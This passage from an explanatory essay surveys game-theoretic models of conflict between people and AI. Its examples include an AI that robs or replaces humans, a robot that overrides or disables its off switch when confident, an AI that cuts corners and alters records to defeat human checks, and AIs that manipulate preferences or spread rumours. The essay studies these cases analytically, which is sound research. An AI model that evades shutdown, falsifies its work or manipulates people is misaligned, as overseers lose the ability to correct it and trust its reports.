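Thompson says human welfare gets worse from each case to the next, but his payoffs don't quite fit this. In the second and third cases, the AI takes people's zinc and gives them nothing in return. In the last case, a patient AI pays people, and they do as well as they would from ordinary trade.

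The more serious problem is the assumption that the AI gets less zinc after robbing people. If it could replace them with machines, *s* might be 7 instead of 2. The AI would then take everything however patient it was, because taxing people would be better for it only if δ were above 1. Patience can also make people worse off. Suppose the AI could spend one period replacing people with machines, earning nothing in that period and 8 in each later one. With the original *s* of 2, it steals if δ is below 1/2, taxes people if δ is between 1/2 and 3/4, and replaces them if δ is above 3/4. Thompson again appeals to comparative advantage, since the AI may have better uses for its computing power than making zinc.

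Other results depend on moves that the model leaves out. People who refuse to produce a surplus can hold out for payment only if the AI can't force them to work. The first case also assumes that people notice every theft. If undetected theft is worth 10 to the AI, trade 6, and punished theft −10, the AI steals whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. An AI that is good at hiding its actions might lower the chance that far, so intelligence could matter even if the AI had no more force than people.

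### Is a superhuman AI impossible if people can read its program?

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proved that four assumptions cannot all be true:

- A superhuman AI exists. It outperforms a representative person in at least one game, no game lets the person outperform it, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average.
- The person has access to the AI's program and can see its strategy.
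- The person is rational and chooses the best response to that strategy.
- The person has "freedom of the mind", which means that the AI can't copy their brain and so can't always predict them.

The proof uses the *centipede game*. In a ten-step version, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Whoever stops at step *k* gets *k* + 1, and the other player gets *k* − 1. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10. At step 10, the second player gets 11 by stopping and only 10 by continuing. Expecting the second player to stop there, the first player stops at step 9, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier step. In subgame perfect equilibrium, the first player therefore stops immediately and gets 2, while the second gets nothing. In experiments, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn much more.

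An AI that usually stops immediately would therefore do worse than the average person. But if it usually continues, a person who has read its program can stop one step before it does. Suppose the AI goes first and plans to stop at step 7. The person stops at step 6 and gets 7, while the AI gets 5. If they swap roles and the AI plans to stop at step 8, the person stops at step 7 and gets 8, while the AI gets 6. The person wins both games, so the AI isn't superhuman.

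This definition of "superhuman" is very strict. The AI loses both games but earns far more than it would by stopping immediately, and what it earns may matter more to its owner than whether it wins. KataGo lost repeatedly to an expert who had learned its weakness, so by this definition it wouldn't be superhuman even at Go.

Ismail also considers dropping each assumption about the person. Without access to the program, the person has to guess the AI's strategy and may guess wrong. An irrational person might respond badly even after reading the program. In either case, a superhuman AI becomes possible.

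The result is less definite without the assumption that the person is unpredictable. The person can still read the AI's program, but the AI may be able to predict the person too. Ismail argues that, in general, the two players can't both be rational and predict each other correctly. One may outguess the other, perhaps because it has more computing power, so the AI might win every game. He therefore recommends strictly regulating digital copies of human brains and banning people from giving such an AI access to human brains.

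Such rules might not keep people unpredictable, since the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained steered people using only records of their choices. Being able to simulate the AI, as Alice did above, may protect people better, because they can see what it predicts and do something else. But most people who use a commercial AI over the internet can't run its program, so they lack the access that the theorem requires, even if no AI can read their minds.

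### When would an AI let people switch it off?

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot wants exactly what is best for the person, so the conflict comes entirely from what each of them knows. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows the plan's value to them, *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

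Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 7, because the person stops the plan when it is bad. More generally, if π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth *U*, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = *E*[π(*U*)*U*] − max(*E*[*U*], 0).

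Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good, so this is another case in which free information can't hurt a player.

The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose they choose correctly only with probability *r*. Waiting is then worth 10*r* − 3, which is better than acting immediately only if *r* is above 70%. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, a robot that puts the probability of its plan being good above 50% should defer only if the person's probability of choosing correctly is higher still. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler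 an off switch.

They also model a person who chooses by the logit rule from quantal response equilibrium. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²*E*[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π′(*U*) is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the plan's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person responds strongly to the plan's value, and less when it expects the person to overrule a plan it strongly favours.

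As a superior AI learns more about what people want, its confidence rises, while their reliability may stay the same. Once it is 95% sure of a plan, it should defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time. If its confidence is justified, overriding people serves their interests. But if it is 95% sure and right only 60% of the time, it will override a person who is right 80% of the time, even though acting immediately is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 4. A developer can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options.

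Later versions of the off-switch game changed how the players exchange information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the problem as a Bayesian game and stresses that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends the robot a message about their preferences. Cheap talk works well here because the person and the robot want the same thing, so the person has no incentive to lie.

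The result depends on that shared goal. If the robot had a goal unrelated to the person's, it would learn nothing useful from the person's decision, so waiting could never beat the better of its other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a robot with the right goal might have a reason to disable the switch if it could learn about the person's preferences in some other way. The model also assumes that these preferences are fixed, which is doubtful if an AI can change them, as discussed below.

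### When users stop checking

People can also give up control gradually, without any contest with an AI. Hila models users who decide how carefully to check an AI's work. They can work through every answer themselves, accept nearly everything, or do something in between, such as checking only when a lot is at stake. They change approach as they find errors, gain or lose trust, and notice how much effort checking takes.

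The dilemma arises between users. Suppose two colleagues each get 3 if both check their AI's work and 1 if neither does. If only one checks, that person gets 0, while the other gets 4 by saving time and benefiting from the colleague's care. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does. Hila expects this to produce *delegation lock-in*, in which even careful users stop checking because they can't compete with faster colleagues. Undetected errors then spread, and people gradually lose the ability to notice them.

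Changing the payoffs can solve this problem. If an employer imposes a penalty of more than 1 for unchecked work, checking becomes the better choice whatever the other person does. Hila similarly argues that institutions can change users' incentives through audits and penalties, and that open discussion can create a sense of obligation in small groups. But he assumes the order of the payoffs instead of measuring it, and there might be no dilemma if users suffered most of the harm from their own mistakes.

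In this dilemma, the AI's work is either reliable or prone to errors no matter how much people check, so the AI isn't a player. Adding the AI from the checking game would make lock-in more dangerous, because that AI cuts corners once it expects people to stop checking.

### Where is the greater intelligence?

Few of these models would change if the AI were no more intelligent than a person. Both sides reason equally well in the games about shutdown and mutual attack. Thompson's AI has overwhelming force, but his arguments come from economists' work on human rulers and bandits. The robot in the off-switch game knows less than the person about what the person wants. Ismail's theorem does concern prediction, but it doesn't cover an AI that is good at predicting people and still makes mistakes.

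Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020) represent greater intelligence more directly in *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* They simulated 500 individuals who met in randomly generated games where each player had four actions. People saw a distorted version of the payoffs and played an equilibrium of the game they thought they were in. An AI acting for its owner saw the true payoffs and could also predict a person's action, though not another AI's.

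People could buy an AI if they had earned enough. Some AIs were selfish, and some maximised the two players' total payoff. Others, called "human conscious", tried to benefit their owners without leaving other people worse off on average than if they had faced a person. The table compares average total payoffs when only one kind of AI was available.

| Who has an AI | People without one | People with one |
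|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 149 | – |
| 25% have a selfish AI | 31 | 510 |
| 40% have a human-conscious AI | 172 | 168 |
| Everyone has a selfish AI | – | 150 |
| Everyone has an AI that maximises the total | – | 378 |

Selfish AIs made their owners rich mostly at other people's expense, and their spread stopped at 25% because nobody else could afford one. When Fernandes and colleagues made every kind of AI available for free, selfish ones took over. The average payoff then returned to about 150, since the AIs had no advantage over one another. Everyone would have done much better with AIs that maximised the total payoff, but individuals always preferred to give these up. Human-conscious AIs helped everyone, but selfish ones displaced them when both were available, so Fernandes and colleagues conclude that human-conscious AIs would need outside regulation.

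The simulation still makes prediction easy, because people play the same way whether or not their opponent can foresee their action. That rules out Brams's paradox, so selfish AIs might earn less if people knew about the forecasts and responded to them.

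## What do equilibrium models leave out about manipulation?

The models so far specify each player's information, actions and payoffs. None of them has a term for manipulation, so judging whether an AI has manipulated someone requires a definition from outside the game. Philosophers have proposed many definitions but haven't agreed on one.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups. One group defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages but hardly anything people do to each other in daily life. A more popular version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But this excludes most nagging,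 guilt trips and peer pressure, which are usually obvious to their targets.

Other philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. This explains what Iago does to Othello, but a teenager can nag for a new phone without tricking anyone. Pressure accounts fit the teenager better, because they define manipulation as making someone worse off for refusing, without going as far as coercion. They leave out deception, so most of their defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

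Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle says both work by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty state of mind, while pressure makes them give in against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work, because manipulation is a matter of degree and no single feature is essential to it.

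Some of the machines in earlier sections count as manipulative under some of these accounts but not others. The extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma left people worse off if they refused, so it fits the pressure account but not the trickery one. The adversary that timed rewards to make one square look better tricked people without pressuring them. A machine that wins at matching pennies by predicting people fits neither account, because it can win without changing their choices.

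### A definition for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses four axes to describe manipulation that an AI's designers never intended. Each axis has its own difficulty.

| Axis | What an investigator asks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does changing people raise the system's reward in training? | A system may ignore an incentive, or copy manipulation from its training data without one |
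| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning how its behaviour will serve a goal? | Nobody agrees on how to measure this |
| Covertness | How little does the person know about the way the system is trying to change them? | People can be wrong about this, and so can designers |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the influence? | The answer depends on values and on what "without" means |

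Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's decisions through the person's state of mind to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to influence that state of mind. For example, a service that recommends posts may get more clicks later by changing what its users like now.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When people know about the influence, they call it persuasion if those people agree to it and coercion if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert. Their objection seems right, since "coercion" poorly describes a guilt trip that the target can still refuse.

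Including intent in the definition is just as awkward, because a regulator can't easily look inside a system for a plan. But without intent, the definition would include a harmful trick that a system tried once at random. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers, the product or the user, or asking instead whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence law.

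A game's payoffs show the AI's incentives, and an AI that best-responds at least behaves as if it intends to act on them. To judge covertness and harm, a theorist must also know what the person believes and what would have happened otherwise.

### Why payoffs can't settle the question

Suppose a shop's AI sells a heater that is worth $100 to a customer and costs the shop $40. The table compares two sales.

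| What the AI does | Customer gains | Shop gains |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a fixed price of $90, and the customer knows all the facts | $10 | $50 |
| Asks $60 and falsely says the price will rise tomorrow, when it will fall to $45 | $40 | $20 |

Earning more than the other player is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. At the fixed price, the shop gains five times as much as the customer without manipulating anyone. When the AI lies, it tricks the customer out of $15, even though the customer still gains twice as much as the shop.

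Suppose the AI had been telling the truth when it said the price would rise. The customer would still have bought the heater for $60, and each side would have gained the same amount as before. So the payoffs can be identical whether or not the AI manipulated the customer.

A lie can even leave its target better off, for example if the heater would otherwise have sold out overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few, if any, philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

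### Moves the person has never imagined

Standard game theory assumes that all players know which moves are possible. In 1977, Peter Bennett proposed *hypergames*, which drop this assumption. The analyst writes down a separate game for each player, as that player sees it, and if necessary adds what each player thinks the other's game looks like. Each player chooses a strategy that makes sense in their own game, and the real outcome depends on how those choices combine.

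The checking game shows how much this can matter. Suppose the AI has a third option, which is to cut corners and alter the record so that a check finds nothing wrong. The person knows only about the options in the first two columns.

| | AI works properly | AI cuts corners | AI cuts corners and alters the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 4, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Person checks | 3, 2 | 2, 0 | −1, 2.5 |

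The person checks a third of the time and expects to average 2.67. The AI would get 2 from either of its familiar actions but 2.5 from altering the record, so it always alters the record, and the person averages −1/3 instead.

Suppose the person could have done the work themselves for a payoff of 1. They give it to the AI because they expect 2.67. If they had known about the third column, they would have seen that the AI would never work properly, because altering the record always gives it a higher payoff. They would then have kept the task, since their average payoff in the full game's only equilibrium is 0.

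Always checking guaranteed the person a payoff of 2 in the original game, but in this one it gives them −1. A person can rely on their security level only if they have thought of everything the AI can do.

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) extends Nash equilibrium to games in which players may be unaware of some possible moves. In a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, each player has a separate strategy for every version of the game they might believe they are playing, and each strategy is a best response within that version. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every such game has at least one generalized Nash equilibrium.

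In their main example, both players do worse when the person doesn't know everything the AI can do. The person can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue and let the AI choose between two options. One option gives the person 2 and the AI 3, while the other gives the person 0 and the AI 2. A person who doesn't know about the first option expects to get 0 by continuing, so they stop. The person then gets 1 instead of 2 and the AI gets 1 instead of 3, so the AI would gain by explaining what it can do.

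Doubt about the other player's awareness can have the same effect. Suppose both players know every move, but the person thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI has overlooked its better option. Continuing is then worth 2(1 − *p*) to the person, so the person stops if *p* is above 1/2.

A player with a secret move can also overestimate how secret it is. In an example from Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2020), the only equilibrium of the full game gives each player a payoff of 2. The first player has a secret move and believes the second has never thought of it, but the second has found out and prepares for it. The first player uses the move, expecting 4, and gets 0, while the second gets 1.

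Another of Feinberg's examples shows why silence is more effective against someone who is unaware. A café owner learns that roadworks give his baker's Monday delivery a 50% chance of failing. If he warns her, their contract lets her deliver on Tuesday at full price, which gives her a payoff of 3 and him −2. If he says nothing, she attempts the delivery on Monday and each has an expected payoff of 0, so he keeps quiet. The baker learns nothing from his silence because she has never considered roadworks, whereas the used-car buyers described earlier knew that tests existed and could treat a missing result as bad news.

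*Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007) combined unawareness with private information and proved that equilibria exist in those games too. But someone, whom Halpern and Rêgo describe as an omniscient modeller, still has to write down the full game. Nobody can do that for an AI whose options include things no person has thought of.

In their partial solution, a player who suspects that unknown moves exist adds a "virtual" move to their own model of the game and estimates its payoffs. Chess programs do something similar when they evaluate a position without searching to the end of the game. Whether to trust the AI at all may depend on this estimate, which the theory doesn't provide.

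### When the AI changes what people want

Equilibrium analysis also takes payoffs as fixed, but people's preferences can change while they use an AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by giving a person a changeable "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function *R*_θ for judging the AI's actions, and those actions affect which state comes next.

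In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at 100. Suppose the AI does this every day for ten days.

| Preferences used to judge the ten days | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −1,000 |
| Bob's preferences on each day | 800 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | 1,000 |

An AI that maximises either of the last two totals will convert Bob. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no course of action is best according to all the preferences Bob could have.

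We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether Bob's original or later preferences are the right ones. We also have to judge which changes to his preferences are legitimate. If the AI were instead teaching him music that he hated until he understood it, the numbers could be exactly the same, but many people would side with the later Bob.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible goals for an AI and found problems with all of them. These are some of the more plausible ones:

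- **Serve the person's original preferences.** If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned what he wanted, it would keep him that way. This goal can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The AI makes him a poet and keeps him at it.
- **Serve the preferences the person would have developed without the AI.** The AI then can't help people improve on those preferences. Someone also has to decide what "without the AI" means, which for a recommendation service could be random posts, a competitor's service or no service at all.
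- **Look only one step ahead.** A short-sighted AI has no reason to accept a loss now to change Bob for later. But it may still show people clickbait, which gets a click today and costs the service their trust tomorrow.
- **Do only what every version of the person prefers to having no AI.** This rules out harm by any version's standards, but in Bob's case it rules out everything except doing nothing.

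Game theory usually measures harm as a lower payoff, which is a serious problem if an AI can change a person's preferences. The bound on Bayesian persuasion, for example, protects a receiver only while her preferences stay fixed. If the AI changes them, a theorist has to decide whether to calculate her payoff from her old preferences or her new ones before asking whether she lost.

Changes in preferences are less of a problem for definitions of manipulation that don't depend on harm. If the AI changed what Bob wants by inventing evidence, it tricked him, whether he is judged by his old preferences or his new ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also suggest asking people in advance how they want to change, such as how much time they want to spend on a service next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve. The advance answer is more useful for detecting manipulation, because an AI that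 has changed what someone wants may also have made them approve of the change.

### Which equilibrium will people play?

A game may have several equilibria even with fixed payoffs and no hidden moves. Joseph Halpern points out in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium: Solution Concepts for the 21st Century* (2008) that players who meet only once then cannot know which one to expect.

His example of a fragile agreement shows how an AI could take advantage of this. Ten parties are negotiating. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and so is everyone leaving.

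Suppose each party thinks each of the others has an independent 95% chance of staying. The chance that all nine stay is about 63%, so staying is worth about 1.26 and everyone stays. If a rumour lowers the 95% to 90%, the chance that all nine stay falls to about 39%. Staying is then worth about 0.77, so everyone leaves. An AI that wanted the talks to fail could start that rumour without changing anyone's payoffs, and the doubts it spread would prove correct because everyone would leave.

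The same thing can happen in Chicken, where the AI gets 4, 2.5 or 2 depending on the equilibrium. If an AI convinces people that AIs always go straight, their best response is to swerve and the AI's is then to go straight, so the claim comes true because people believe it. This is hard to call trickery, because nobody ends up with a false belief, but the AI still gets its favourite outcome without predicting anything or committing itself to a move.

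Stricter versions of equilibrium, such as subgame perfection, don't help choose among the equilibria in Chicken when both players move at once. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory selects one equilibrium in every game. It treats players in identical positions alike, so in symmetric Chicken it selects the equilibrium in which both players randomize. But a person and an AI may differ in ways the payoffs don't show, such as how many people each can talk to, and those differences could determine what everyone expects.

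### What are game models good for?

A single model can prove that something is possible, even if it isn't realistic in every detail. For example, the checking game with a hidden third column proves that someone can reason perfectly about the game they see and still lose badly.

Investigators can also use these models to narrow down why an AI's messages left someone worse off. If a person does worse on average after listening to an AI than they would have with no message, they must have misjudged the evidence or changed what they wanted. A bound, such as the limit on the prosecutor's convictions, is similarly useful as long as its assumptions hold.

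Equilibrium models can't show how often manipulation happens or how much damage it does. In the checking game, altering the record gave the AI 2.5. If altering it were harder and gave the AI only 1.5, the AI would never do it, and the person would get the 2.67 they expected. The theory doesn't determine which number is right, so estimates have to come from measurements, like those in the experiments on persuasion and bargaining.

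An equilibrium model alone also cannot establish whether manipulation grows with an AI's capability. A more capable AI might find more hidden moves, but it might also find honest work easier, which would reduce its reason to cheat. Researchers would have to compare AIs of different abilities in the same situation to learn which effect is larger.

Game theorists disagree about whether their models should predict anything. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) regards game theory as an abstract study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, "not as an attempt to predict behavior". He thinks a good model should describe a situation as the players perceive it, which may differ from the physical facts. Rubinstein (2001) later wrote that economic theory as a whole lacked an agreed objective and interpretation.

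Many of the researchers in earlier sections do use game theory to predict. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, for example, found that Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices much less accurately than behavioural models did. This is a bad result for anyone who uses equilibrium to forecast choices, but not for Rubinstein, who holds that equilibrium isn't a forecast. A theorist who takes his view, however, can't cite an equilibrium as evidence of what an AI or a person will do.

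Testing a game model is also difficult because a failed prediction may be due to the story told around the game rather than the theory. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer argue that this story, and not only the payoffs, helps theorists choose which solution concept to apply. In the checking game, equilibrium is more plausible if the story describes a thousand similar tasks than if it describes one, because a single task gives the person little basis for correct beliefs about the AI.

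Models of conflict between humanity and AI often mix prediction with an account of strategic reasoning. Salib and Goldstein predict that conflict is the default under current law, but they inferred the payoffs from legal incentives, and nobody has measured them. Their model is more convincing as an account of how the two sides would reason if each saw the other as having those payoffs.
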